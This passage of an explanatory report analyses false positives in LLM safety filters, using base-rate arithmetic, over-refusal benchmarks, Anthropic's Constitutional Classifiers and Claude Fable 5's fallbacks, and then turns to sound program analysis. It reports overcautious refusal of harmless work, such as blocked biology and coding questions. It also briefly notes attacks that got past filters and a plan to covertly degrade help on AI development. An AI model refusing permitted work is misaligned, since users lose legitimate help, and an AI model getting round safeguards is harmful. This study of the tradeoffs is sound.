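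This guarantee assumes that future prompts come from the same population as the calibration prompts, instead of covering a set of permitted edits. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that new kinds of request or attack can break the guarantee. The guard model also defines the risk, so harmful answers it fails to recognise do not count towards the limit.

Kang and colleagues try to avoid refusals by having the model rewrite flagged parts of its answer. The guard checks each claim as the model writes it, and if it flags one, the system deletes the claim and the model tries again. Kang and colleagues prove that the answers follow the model's original distribution, restricted to answers that the guard accepts. The proof assumes that the guard flags every answer whose beginning it flags, and it doesn't cover an extra step that the system uses when the model gets stuck. When the system stores the guard's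 computations between checks, an answer takes less than five seconds, while generating ten answers and picking the safest takes more than 40.

When a filter rewrites responses, a false positive can remove useful content without causing a refusal. If the guard wrongly flags any sentence that recommends the "kill" command, a programmer who asks how to stop a Python process gets an answer without the command. That answer would count as a success when measured by refusal rate. Kang and colleagues report experiments only on the harmful requests in AdvBench and JailbreakBench, with no test on benign requests.

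### Which benign requests the tests contain

These methods' good results on benign requests come from ordinary tasks. Lin and colleagues used instructions about format and content, Cheng and colleagues used exam questions, and Chen and colleagues tuned their detector on datasets that include school mathematics problems. Few of these requests share vocabulary with harmful ones, so a system could do well on all of them and still block the question about the Python process. Cheng and colleagues also fine-tune a model to recognise harmful requests from fragments, which might make it more likely to classify fragments of harmless requests as harmful, and exam questions would be unlikely to reveal this.

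Wang and colleagues mention jailbreak defence in their abstract, but their experiments cover sentiment, news topics and mathematical word problems, with no requests that a model should refuse. The paper therefore gives no false-positive rate for a safety filter.

Kezins and colleagues took their benign and harmful texts from the same toxicity dataset, which makes the two groups harder to tell apart than exam questions and bomb-making requests. This may partly explain why their false-positive rates are much higher than Chen and colleagues' rate of zero, although the filters and thresholds also differ.

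Cheng et al. and Kang et al. already use the harmful requests from JailbreakBench, so a harder test would take little work. Running each system on the benchmark's 100 matched benign requests, with and without its defence, would show any large increase in refusals.

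## Why rare harm makes most flags false

Running a filter on JailbreakBench's benign requests would show its false-positive rate, the share of harmless requests it flags. An operator who acts on the flags also needs to know the precision, the share of flagged requests that are harmful. Precision depends on how common harmful requests are. When they are rare, a filter with a low false-positive rate can still be wrong about nearly everything it flags.

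### Precision from the base rate

Write π for the base rate (the share of all requests that are harmful), D for the detection rate (the share of harmful requests that the filter flags) and F for the false-positive rate. Out of all requests, the filter rightly flags a share πD and wrongly flags a share (1 − π)F. By Bayes' rule,

precision = πD ÷ (πD + (1 − π)F).

Kumar and colleagues certified that erase-and-check in insertion mode detects all of their harmful test prompts, but it wrongly flagged 1.7% of benign ones. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a million requests include 100 harmful ones. At these rates, the filter flags all 100, along with 16,998 of the 999,900 benign requests. Only 100 of the 17,098 flags are right, about 0.6%. Even if the actual false positive rate were 0.2%, the lower end of its confidence interval, fewer than one flag in 20 would be right.

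Solving the formula for F gives the false-positive rate that a precision P requires:

F = D × π/(1 − π) × (1 − P)/P.

For half of the flags to be right, F has to be about 0.01%, which is 170 times lower than 1.7%. For 90% to be right, F has to be about 0.001%. To show with 95% confidence that F is below 0.01%, a tester would need to run about 30,000 benign prompts through the filter without any being flagged, whereas Kumar and colleagues tested 120.

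### Axelsson and the burglar alarm

This problem arose in computer security long before language models. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) examines programs that search a computer system's logs for signs of a break-in. It begins with the example of a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for both sick and healthy people, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick ones.

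Axelsson then imagines a small office network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records, so the base rate is 20 in a million. With perfect detection and a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, 66% of alarms are real. If detection drops to 70%, 58% are still real. But if the false-alarm rate rises to one in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are real, even with perfect detection. He concludes that the false-alarm rate, not the ability to recognise attacks, limits what such a system can achieve.

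His other concern is the person who answers the alarms. Studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested to him that people lose faith in an alarm that is wrong half the time. He mentions the old security wisdom that a burglar should try to get around an alarm during the building's normal working hours, because guards who are used to false alarms are likely to be lax if it goes off.

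Axelsson compared his requirement with published tests of detectors. Those that looked for unusual behaviour had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high, while some that looked for known attacks came close to meeting it. He admits that his base rate is a subjective assumption. His argument about human operators matters less for a safety filter that blocks requests automatically, since software does not start ignoring alarms after many false ones. The arithmetic still applies, but the consequences fall on users whose requests the filter wrongly blocks.

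### Detection is only half of the fraction

A one-sided certificate gives a lower bound on D but does not bound F. A filter proven to detect every harmful request could have a precision of 100%, if it never flags a benign request, or of 0.01%, if it flags everything. Better detection also hardly improves precision. With F at 1.7%, raising D from 92% to 100% increases precision from 0.54% to 0.58%.

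The certificate protects the already low precision from attacks. The unprotected DistilBERT filter missed every attacked prompt once the attack was twelve tokens long, so if all harmful requests carried such an attack, every flag would be false. But the extra checks it requires can reduce precision. If a single check has a false positive rate of 0.1%, 21 independent checks have a combined rate of 2.1%, and precision falls from 9% to 0.5%.

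*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) defines safety risk as the share of malicious queries that a filter passes, and utility as the share of benign queries that it passes. Each rate is measured within one class, so neither depends on how much of the traffic is malicious. Calculating precision from these rates also requires the base rate of malicious queries.

Most test sets don't show this problem because they contain about as many harmful inputs as benign ones. In *Policy Compliance of User Requests in Natural Language for AI Systems* (2026), 47.11% of the 225 test requests break a policy. On that mix, a filter that catches every violation and wrongly flags 1.7% of compliant requests has 98% precision. Kezins and colleagues' filter, built on Llama-3.1-8B, had 97% precision on their 100 harmful and 100 benign texts. If only one text in 10,000 were harmful,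 the same error rates would give it 0.3% precision.

Balanced tests can even reward a useless filter. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests how well a monitor can predict from an AI agent's early steps whether it will act unethically. It pairs each unethical case with an ethical one and scores monitors by F1, which combines precision and detection rate. Flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.667 on this test, and one small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, scored exactly 0.667 in all five subject areas. Three versions of Qwen3Guard, a dedicated safety filter, averaged between 0.18 and 0.26. If only one case in 10,000 were unethical, flagging everything would give an F1 of 0.0002.

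If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a false-positive rate of 1% makes 99% of flags false. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) notes that real deployments often need rates below 1%. It found that models which reasoned before answering were more accurate overall at detecting unsafe text, but caught less of it at those low false-positive rates. A developer who chose a filter by its overall accuracy would therefore pick the wrong one for deployment.

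### How common are harmful requests?

The one-in-10,000 figure is an assumption, and published measurements differ from it and from each other, largely because they count different things.

In *WildChat* (2024), a collection of a million ChatGPT conversations, the automatic classifier Detoxify flagged 8.12% of users' messages as toxic, and OpenAI's Moderation tool flagged 6.05%. Both flagged 3.73%, about a third of the messages that either flagged. Sexual content accounted for 88.51% of the messages that Moderation flagged, so about 0.7% of all messages were flagged for anything else. Using Moderation, *ShareChat* (2025) reports a rate of 2.9% for its own collection of chatbot conversations, and *WildChat* reports 3.08% for another collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M.

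These are rates of flags, and flags include false positives. The flag rate is πD + (1 − π)F, so

π = (flag rate − F) ÷ (D − F).

Suppose that Moderation catches 90% of toxic messages. If its false-positive rate is 5%, its 6.05% flag rate in WildChat implies that 1.2% of messages are toxic. If its false-positive rate is 6%, the same flag rate implies that 0.06% are toxic, about twenty times fewer. The flag rate therefore gives no reliable estimate of a small base rate when false positives are about as common as flags.

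For the most dangerous requests, the best evidence is an upper limit on how many a filter caught. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In December 2025 it flagged 0.05% of real queries. Some of those flags may have been wrong, so the filter caught at most one harmful request per 2,000 queries, and it may have missed others. Assuming it caught every harmful request, 20% of its flags were right if one query in 10,000 was harmful, and 0.2% were right if one in a million was.

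OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages to ChatGPT show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.05% contain signs of suicidal thoughts. These messages come from people in distress, so the figures are only a rough guide to how many people have bad intentions. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially, because small differences in measurement have a large effect when events are so rare. In a footnote, it uses the same comparison as Axelsson, a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

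Small rates also produce large counts at high volume. According to the technology site Gizmodo, OpenAI claimed to handle about 18 billion messages a week. If 0.01% of those were harmful, a filter that caught all of them and had a false-positive rate of 0.01% would be right in about half of its flags, and would wrongly flag about 1.8 million messages a week.

The table gives the precision of a filter with full detection.

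| Base rate | F = 1.7% | F = 0.1% | F = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 91% | 99% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 2.9% | 33% | 83% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.6% | 9% | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.006% | 0.1% | 1% |

With a false-positive rate of 1.7%, most flags are false whenever fewer than about 1.7% of requests are harmful. Weapons requests are well below that share, but requests that violate a broad policy on toxic or sexual content may not be, and the published estimates of their share are too uncertain to tell.

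### From requests to sessions

People notice refusals over a whole session of work. If a filter flags 0.05% of benign requests and its errors are independent, a session of 100 requests contains at least one false flag with probability

1 − (1 − 0.0005)^100 = 4.9%.

A programmer whose coding assistant sends hundreds of requests a day would meet a false flag every few weeks or oftener.

Tech Jacks Solutions reports that, in Anthropic's early data, the classifier on Claude Fable 5 sent users to a weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. No outside party has verified this figure, and it is not a rate per request. If each affected session had one flagged request, 5% of sessions would mean 0.05% of requests in sessions of 100 requests, or 0.5% in sessions of ten.

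False flags also cluster by subject, so the independence assumption is doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues found that one component of their filter flagged benign scientific requests more often than an ordinary classifier did. Anthropic later retrained Fable 5's biology classifier to block fewer harmless questions. Suppose all the false flags fall on the 1% of sessions that concern biology, and the filter wrongly flags 5% of the requests in them. The filter still wrongly flags 0.05% of all requests on average, but only about 1% of sessions contain a false flag, and each of those contains about five.

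### Replies to the base-rate argument

Low precision does much less damage if a flag only triggers a second check, as in Cunningham and colleagues' two-stage system. Each flag multiplies the odds that a request is harmful by D/F. In the example with erase-and-check, the first flag raises the odds from one in 9,999 to one in 170. If a second check catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of benign ones, 36% of the requests flagged by both checks are harmful. But the benign requests that reach the second check are the difficult ones, and if it wrongly flags a quarter of them, precision is only 2%.

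Attackers also tend to try repeatedly. Cunningham and colleagues' hired testers made about 198,000 attempts and found one serious weakness, so a real attacker is likely to trigger many flags. Suppose that one session in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, who always collects at least three flags, and that each of the 100 requests in an ordinary session has an independent 0.05% chance of a false flag. Only about one ordinary session in 50,000 then has three or more flags, and attackers account for 84% of all sessions with that many. If all the false flags fall on the biologists instead, most biologists also reach three, and the attackers' share drops to about 1%. Attackers can also spread their attempts over many accounts, so that each account collects fewer flags.

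Some operators already combine evidence over time. OpenAI describes combining signs of risk across messages in cases of self-harm and harm to others, and says it may explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity. For computer networks, *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies for responding to signals, since acting on every signal is costly and ignoring them all makes the detector useless.

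A rare catastrophe may be bad enough to justify many false alarms. Let L be the expected loss from letting one harmful request through, and c the loss from wrongly flagging a benign one. A filter is better than no filter if

πD × L > (1 − π)F × c.

With one harmful request in 10,000, full detection and F at 1.7%, L has to be more than 170 times c. But a developer usually has an ordinary filter already, and should ask what the certified one adds. Suppose the ordinary filter catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.05% of benign ones. The certified filter catches another 10% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags another 1.65% of the benign ones, so it is worth having only if

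0.0001 × 0.10 × L > 0.9999 × 0.0165 × c,

which means that L must be more than about 1,650 times c. If a false flag wastes a dollar's worth of someone's time, L has to exceed $1,650. For a catastrophe that would cost $10 billion, this holds if each harmful request that gets through has more than a one in six million chance of causing it. If only one request in a million is harmful, the chance has to be more than one in 60,000. Nobody has measured these chances, and people who agree on every error rate can still disagree about whether to use the filter.

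L should count only the harm that the answer adds to what the attacker could do anyway. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) discusses a method that got past the model's cybersecurity filter and, in one case, produced code that exploited a software flaw. Every weaker model that Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, so L for that request was small. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the method in over 99% of cases, and accepted that it would flag more benign coding requests. The filters deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a "safety margin", and it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which lowers c, the loss from a false flag. If c falls from a dollar to ten cents, the certified filter in the example is worth having once L exceeds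 $165.

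## Refusals of benign requests by classifiers without certificates

Anthropic's filters have no certificates, and no certified filter is known to run at scale, so the evidence from real use comes from filters that developers harden by trial and error. Developers train a classifier on known attacks, pay people to break it, and retrain it on whatever gets through. These filters can be as cautious as certified ones. Researchers also test language models and their defences on harmless prompts chosen to provoke refusals, which gives cleaner measurements but on less realistic requests.

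### Tests designed to provoke refusals

XSTest, which includes the question about the Python process, is the best known of these tests. OR-Bench, which Cui and colleagues published in 2024, applies the same idea to a much larger set of prompts. They found that models that refuse more harmful prompts also tend to refuse more harmless ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) suggests this happens because stronger safety training may make a model over-cautious about any prompt that resembles a harmful one.

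Defences added to a finished model show a similar but less consistent pattern. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, applied 11 defences to six open models and tested each combination on XSTest. The table gives some of their results for Mistral 7B.

| Defence | How it works | Unsafe prompts not refused | Safe prompts refused outright |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 28.0% | 0.4% |
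| Llama Guard | A separate model checks the answer | 25.5% | 0.8% |
| Intention Analysis | The model works out the user's intent first | 14.0% | 5.2% |
| Perplexity check | Rejects text that a language model finds improbable | 27.5% | 11.6% |
| Self-Defend | The model examines the request before answering | 1.0% | 80.8% |

Across the 11 defences and the undefended model, those that refuse more unsafe prompts also tend to refuse more safe ones, with a rank correlation of about 0.6 (1 would mean identical rankings). Self-Defend stops almost every unsafe prompt but also refuses four in five safe ones. The perplexity check refuses many safe prompts and stops almost no unsafe ones, probably because it is designed to detect gibberish and XSTest's unsafe prompts are ordinary English.

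The perplexity check did even worse on ordinary messages from Open Assistant, a collection of real user queries. All six models refused 43% to 45% of them with the check, compared with 3% or less without a defence. Zhang, Chen and colleagues nevertheless say it is often the safest default for a general-purpose assistant, because it left scores on exam and mathematics questions almost unchanged. Unlike exam questions, which are polished prose, people's own messages contain typing errors and sentence fragments, to which a language model may assign low probability.

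Llama Guard had the opposite problem. It hardly changed refusals on XSTest, but with it in place, Llama 3.1's accuracy fell from 53% to 15% on health questions and from 31% to 9% on law questions. Accuracy on mathematics stayed at 48%. The low health and law scores are close to what guessing would give, and they don't show whether the guard blocked the answers or the scoring program failed to read them.

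*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) counts a false refusal whenever a benign prompt gets no answer, because it makes no difference to the user whether a filter or the model refused. On 100 benign prompts matched to harmful ones, the undefended model refused 8%, and adding a guard model raised this to 26%. A prompt that primed the model to refuse raised it to 39%. With the same priming, the rate on 400 prompts from OR-Bench was 86%. The confidence intervals for the last two figures (30–49% and 82–89%) are far apart, so the choice of benign prompts matters as much as the choice of defence.

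Averages over several test sets can hide the same effect. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports that its detector wrongly flags an average of 1.1 to 1.4% of harmless prompts over seven sets, depending on the underlying model. The average includes school mathematics problems, on which the detector made no errors, but on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, it flagged 2.9 to 6.1%. Programming tasks were difficult for other detectors. *SelfGrader* (2026) found that its method, combined with a model from Self-Defend, flagged up to 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming exercises.

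Rewording a request can change whether a model refuses it. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) took 2,000 prompts from OR-Bench and two similar collections and generated five paraphrases of each. They sent the roughly 10,700 prompts that passed automatic checks to nine models. Llama 2 refused around 60% of them, OpenAI's o3 8.2%, GPT-4o mini 3.8% and Qwen 2.5 1.9%.

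For each refused prompt, Anonto and colleagues found the five most similar prompts that the model had accepted, and scored how differently the model had processed the refused prompt and the accepted ones. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B each refused 4.7% of the prompts, but the score exceeded the researchers' threshold for 41% of Mistral's refusals and only 0.4% of Qwen's. Two models with the same refusal rate can therefore differ in how consistently they refuse. Some of the refusals may have been correct, because the automatic checks kept only prompts with a medium risk score and no person confirmed that each was harmless.

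Testing only harmful prompts would miss all of these problems. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a model that refused 99% of harmful prompts written in look-alike characters and also 99% of harmless ones.

### Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first version of Anthropic's weapons filter. Its "constitution" is a written list of what the filter should block and allow. A language model generates example requests and answers for each item, and the researchers train two classifiers on them. One reads the user's input, and the other reads the answer as the protected model writes it and can stop it at any point.

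The researchers first built a prototype that put robustness ahead of everything else, and invited 405 people to attack it. About 183 actively took part, for an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. None found a method that made the model answer all ten forbidden questions in even half the detail of an unrestricted model. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which would have made it useless as a product.

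The researchers redesigned the prototype by expanding the list of permitted subjects, adjusting the thresholds and varying the training examples more. The redesigned version refused about 1.74% of traffic, and the attacks that people had tried on the prototype succeeded less often against it. Most of the prototype's refusals were therefore unnecessary for stopping those attacks. Those attacks were designed for the prototype, however, and attackers who could adapt to the redesigned version might have succeeded more often.

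A third version covered only chemical weapons. On 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points (19 conversations). It blocked more than 95% of a set of automatically generated attacks, compared with 14% for the model alone. Sharma and colleagues had set limits on refusals in advance. They chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks while adding at most 0.5 points of false positives on longer WildChat conversations and 5 points on OR-Bench, and flagging at most 5% of single WildChat queries. Low refusals on everyday conversation were therefore a design requirement, and the classifier's quality determined how many attacks it could catch within these limits.

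The filter made many more errors on chemistry. Sharma and colleagues took 1,000 chemistry queries from WildChat and found that the model itself refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The false-positive rate was 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions, and 26.05% on those from GPQA, which tests science at graduate level.

They attribute the GPQA result mainly to the classifier's limited understanding of difficult chemistry, because larger classifiers generally made fewer such errors at the same robustness. That suggests the problem will shrink as models improve. But they compared the classifiers at only 20% robustness, so the trend may not hold at the level a deployed filter needs.

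The researchers also found that classifiers caught far fewer attacks when trained without examples from the list of permitted subjects. The thresholds depend on how the classifier scores harmless queries, so a classifier that gives many of them high scores needs a higher threshold, which lets more attacks through. Reducing errors on benign requests can therefore allow a lower threshold that catches more attacks.

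Some refusals were deliberate. Sharma and colleagues instructed the classifiers to flag every conversation that teaches the model a cipher or an invented language, whatever its content, because attackers use these to hide requests. If someone teaches the model a code for a children's puzzle, the request is harmless, but the refusal is correct under the written policy and doesn't count as a false positive.

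### Screening everything and rechecking a few

Cunningham and colleagues' 2026 successor, the filter that flagged 0.05% of real queries, has two stages. A probe, a small calculation on numbers that the language model already produces, screens every exchange. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system makes its final decision from a weighted average of the two scores. If every refused query went through both stages, only about one in 110 escalated queries was refused. Wrongly flagging a benign query at the probe stage usually adds a little computing time but doesn't cause a refusal, so the developers can set a low threshold for escalation.

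The probe checks each answer as the model writes it, and a single flag ends the answer. Longer answers therefore give the probe more chances to flag harmless text, much as extra erased copies do in erase-and-check. To reduce this risk, Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens and apply a running average in use, so one odd word can't stop an otherwise harmless answer.

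They compared this system with three earlier designs. A high-risk weakness is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

| System | Production queries refused | High-risk weaknesses per 100,000 attack attempts | Computing cost relative to the last generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation, separate input and output classifiers | 0.073% | 1.87 | 100% |
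| One classifier that reads input and output together | 0.038% | 0.89 | 150% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 0.036% | 0.88 | 27.8% |
| Two stages, with a probe | 0.050% | 0.51 | 3.5% |

Cunningham and colleagues contrast their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% of 2025, but the earlier figure was the increase in refusals from a chemical-weapons filter on a different model. Their table suggests a smaller improvement, from 0.073% to 0.050%, and the final system refuses slightly more than the two intermediate ones. The previous generation had more refusals and a higher rate of weaknesses than the other three systems, so better design can reduce both together. The differences among those three are less certain, because their weakness rates are based on two, five and one discovered weaknesses.

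The 0.05% comes from a shadow deployment on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a shadow deployment, a filter normally scores real requests without acting on them. If that was the case here, the filter blocked no requests, so the figure doesn't show whether people complain or rephrase when they are refused.

OpenAI also uses two stages for biology, according to Cunningham and colleagues, but its first stage identifies the topic instead of looking for attacks. Every biologist's question would then go to the second stage, which alone would determine how often biologists are refused.

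### Claude Fable 5 and the safety margin

The filters on Claude Fable 5 were far more cautious. When Anthropic launched the model on 9 June 2026, the classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training a competing model on Claude's answers. Anthropic's own apps notified users whenever Opus 4.8 answered in Fable 5's place. According to Anthropic, these fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions.

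Many of these fallbacks were intentional, because Anthropic had widened its safety margin, the set of probably harmless requests that it blocks anyway. The company later said it had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked rather than hold the model back for weeks or months while it improved the classifier.

In Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, a journalist describes asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after its launch. The question triggered a downgrade to a weaker model, but Fable 5 answered it normally soon afterwards.

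A different safeguard caused more anger. Anthropic had planned to reduce the quality of Fable 5's help with developing advanced language models without telling users. Simon Willison (2026) quoted the company's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent a proportionate share of the traffic, at least 30% of their requests would be affected. They probably send more, which would lower that figure, but the overall average is still a poor guide to how the safeguard would affect an AI research group.

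The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling", and within two days of the launch Anthropic replaced it with a visible fallback to Opus 4.8. If the plan had gone ahead, users couldn't have counted its false positives, because an affected answer would have looked like an ordinary poor answer.

Reactions also depended on what people used the model for. Fortune (2026) quoted a critic who argued that concentrating such capabilities slows scientific progress. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI and innovation at Wharton, wrote that Fable 5 outperformed basically every other public model he had used. He did not focus on the restrictions.

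### What evaluators ran into

Organisations that test new models were among the first outsiders to measure the fallbacks, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, collects their results. Artificial Analysis, which combines ten tests into an index, recorded a fallback on roughly 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. The model refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, which tests how well an AI system carries out long tasks by itself. Vals AI, another evaluator, reported refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

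How much refusals lowered benchmark scores depended heavily on whether a weaker model answered the flagged requests instead. Most evaluators used Anthropic's API, where flagged requests were refused unless the customer had turned on this fallback. With fallback, Vals AI measured Fable 5's accuracy at 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, the most demanding subset of GPQA. Counting refusals as failures lowered accuracy to 55.56% and moved the model from second place to 94th. The filter must therefore have blocked at least 37.6% of the questions, none of which came from an attacker. On Vals AI's overall index, which covers many kinds of work, the same change lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

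Fallback was less effective on long tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, and Opus 4.8 passed 15.8% of those same tasks. When Opus 4.8 took over from Fable 5, the pass rate was 17.6%. The tasks that triggered the filter may have been harder, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the fallback. The combined pass rate of 22.0% implies that the fallback affected about 15% of the scored tasks, not 35%, so the evaluators may have counted refusals and results on different sets of tasks.

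Evaluators could also miss a fallback. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the change of model appeared in a separate log entry and not in the text of the answer, so evaluators who did not search the logs would have credited Opus 4.8's answers to Fable 5.

### Moving the boundary

On 12 June, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around its safeguards. Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July. The model returned with the stricter cybersecurity classifier, but Anthropic didn't say how many more harmless coding requests this classifier flags. The estimate of fewer than 5% of sessions predates this change, so it doesn't describe the redeployed model.

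Anthropic then explained that it sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories, from most clearly dangerous to most clearly benign. The safety margin largely overlaps with the category of low-risk uses that could serve either attack or defence, and Anthropic can widen or narrow the margin.

Anthropic reduced the margin for biology first. On 7 August, it announced that a retrained classifier had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests. With advice from internal and external experts, the company had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, the same remedy that worked for Sharma and colleagues. The drop means that many of the earlier fallbacks came from how broadly the company had drawn the boundary.

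An 85% reduction still leaves about one in seven of the earlier fallbacks, and these are unlikely to affect the same people as before. Anthropic expected the change to help people asking about symptoms or laboratory results, and doctors and nurses doing clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, and the company said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research. Anthropic has since introduced a verification programme that gives life scientists access to models with more permissive safeguards.

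Anthropic also loosened the cybersecurity filter with Fable 5.1, released on 1 September. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* claims 60% fewer false positives, partly because users may now search software for vulnerabilities, though not write code that exploits them. The 60% therefore doesn't measure how much better the classifier has become at recognising harmless requests, because allowing a category that the filter used to block removes its errors on that category without improving the classifier.

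Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports the improvement as roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users. This is a different measure, because an intervention can be correct. Axios also reports 85% fewer interventions for medical and biology questions, which probably refers to the August change and not to a further reduction.

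### Traffic and test questions side by side

Companies usually report how often a filter triggers, not its false-positive rate. If harm is rare, the trigger rate still gives a useful upper limit. With π for the base rate, as before,

false-positive rate ≤ trigger rate ÷ (1 − π).

A filter that triggers on 0.05% of requests wrongly flags at most about 0.05% of benign ones. This limit applies only to the average over all traffic, not to the rate per session.

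The next table puts the companies' figures beside the tests. The rows for Fable 5 describe the model at its launch in June.

| Filter | Inputs | Blocked or rerouted |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 | Claude.ai conversations | 0.38 points more than without the filter |
| Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 | Chatbot users' chemistry queries | 3.4 points more than without the filter |
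| Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 | MMLU chemistry questions | 1.50% |
| Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 | GPQA chemistry questions | 26.05% |
| Two-stage successor, 2026 | Queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.05% |
| Fable 5 | Users' sessions | under 5% |
| Fable 5 | Artificial Analysis's tasks | about 8% |
| Fable 5 | Agents' Last Exam | about 35% |
| Fable 5 | Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | nearly 100% |

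The figures from traffic and from tests can all be right, because an average over traffic is a weighted sum:

average rate = sum over subjects of (share of requests × rate for that subject).

If conversations at the level of GPQA chemistry made up 1.5% of the traffic and the 2025 filter refused 26% of them, those refusals alone would account for the entire 0.38-point increase in the refusal rate. Test sets overstate how often ordinary users are refused, because they contain far more graduate-level science than ordinary conversations do. The 1,000 chemistry queries from WildChat are a useful middle case, since real users wrote them but they cover a single subject.

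Anthropic produced all the traffic figures itself. It alone has the conversations, and it decides which requests count as harmful. Outsiders can test the filter with questions they know are harmless, as the evaluators did. But Anthropic can retune its classifiers at any time, so the results of such tests may soon be out of date.

Users also change their behaviour in response to a filter. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. When a biologist gives up and moves to another model, the trigger rate falls even though the filter is no more accurate. A company could correct for this by rerunning an updated filter on a fixed sample of past conversations and publishing the change in refusals for each subject.

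## False alarms in sound program analysis

A static analyser examines a program's code without running it and reports places where the program might fail, for instance by dividing by zero. A sound analyser reports every possible error of the kind it looks for, so if it reports none, the program has none. Soundness does not require every warning to be correct, and sound analysers also raise false alarms, which are warnings about errors that can never happen. Smaragdakis describes a sound verifier in his lecture slides as a complete bug finder.

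### Why some alarms must be false

Rice's theorem, published in 1953, rules out a perfect analyser. It states that no algorithm can correctly answer, for every program, a question about what the program does when it runs, unless the answer is the same for all programs. For example, adding a division by zero as the last line of a program that contains no division creates a new program that divides by zero exactly when the old one finishes. A perfect detector of such divisions could therefore tell whether any given program ever finishes, and Alan Turing had already shown that no algorithm can do that.

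An analyser must therefore run forever on some programs, miss some errors or raise some false alarms. A sound analyser that always finishes must raise false alarms on some programs, but the theorem doesn't set a minimum number for any particular program. Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues (2007), in *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software*, note that a perfectly precise analyser exists for any finite class of programs, although someone still has to find it.

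Sound analysers avoid the impossible question by over-approximation: they calculate a set of behaviours that includes everything the program can do and usually some things that it can't. Interval analysis, a simple version, gives each variable a range of possible values, as interval bound propagation does with the numbers inside a network. Consider this program:

```
x = a sensor reading from 0 to 10
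if x < 5 then y = 1 else y = -1
z = 10 / y
```

After the first line, x lies between 0 and 10, so the program could take either branch of the second line. One branch sets y to 1 and the other sets it to −1. The analyser keeps only one interval for y, and the smallest one containing both values is [−1, 1]. That interval contains 0, so the analyser warns that the third line may divide by zero, although y is never 0.

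The analyser could avoid the alarm by following the two branches separately to the end, where z is either 10 or −10. But 20 such tests in a row produce more than a million paths, so Blanchet and colleagues use this method only in a few functions that the user selects.

Loops cause a different loss of precision. Suppose a variable starts at 0 and a loop repeatedly halves it and adds a number between 0 and 1. The analyser's upper bound grows from 1 to 1.5 to 1.75 over successive passes, approaching but never reaching 2. To avoid calculating forever, the analyser jumps to a larger bound and checks that the bound holds. If it jumps to infinity, it has to warn that the variable may become too large for the computer to store. If it tries 10 instead, one more pass gives at most 10/2 + 1 = 6, so 10 is a valid bound and the analyser raises no alarm.

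### Fitting Astrée to one family of programs

According to Mauborgne's *ASTRÉE*, Airbus evaluated the existing tools and concluded that it could not hire highly educated experts to run them or investigate too many false alarms. It also concluded that tools that only look for bugs were of little use, because the rules for producing critical software leave very few bugs to find. Astrée, an analyser built at the École normale supérieure in Paris, grew out of a European project that included Airbus, and work on it began informally in December 2001.

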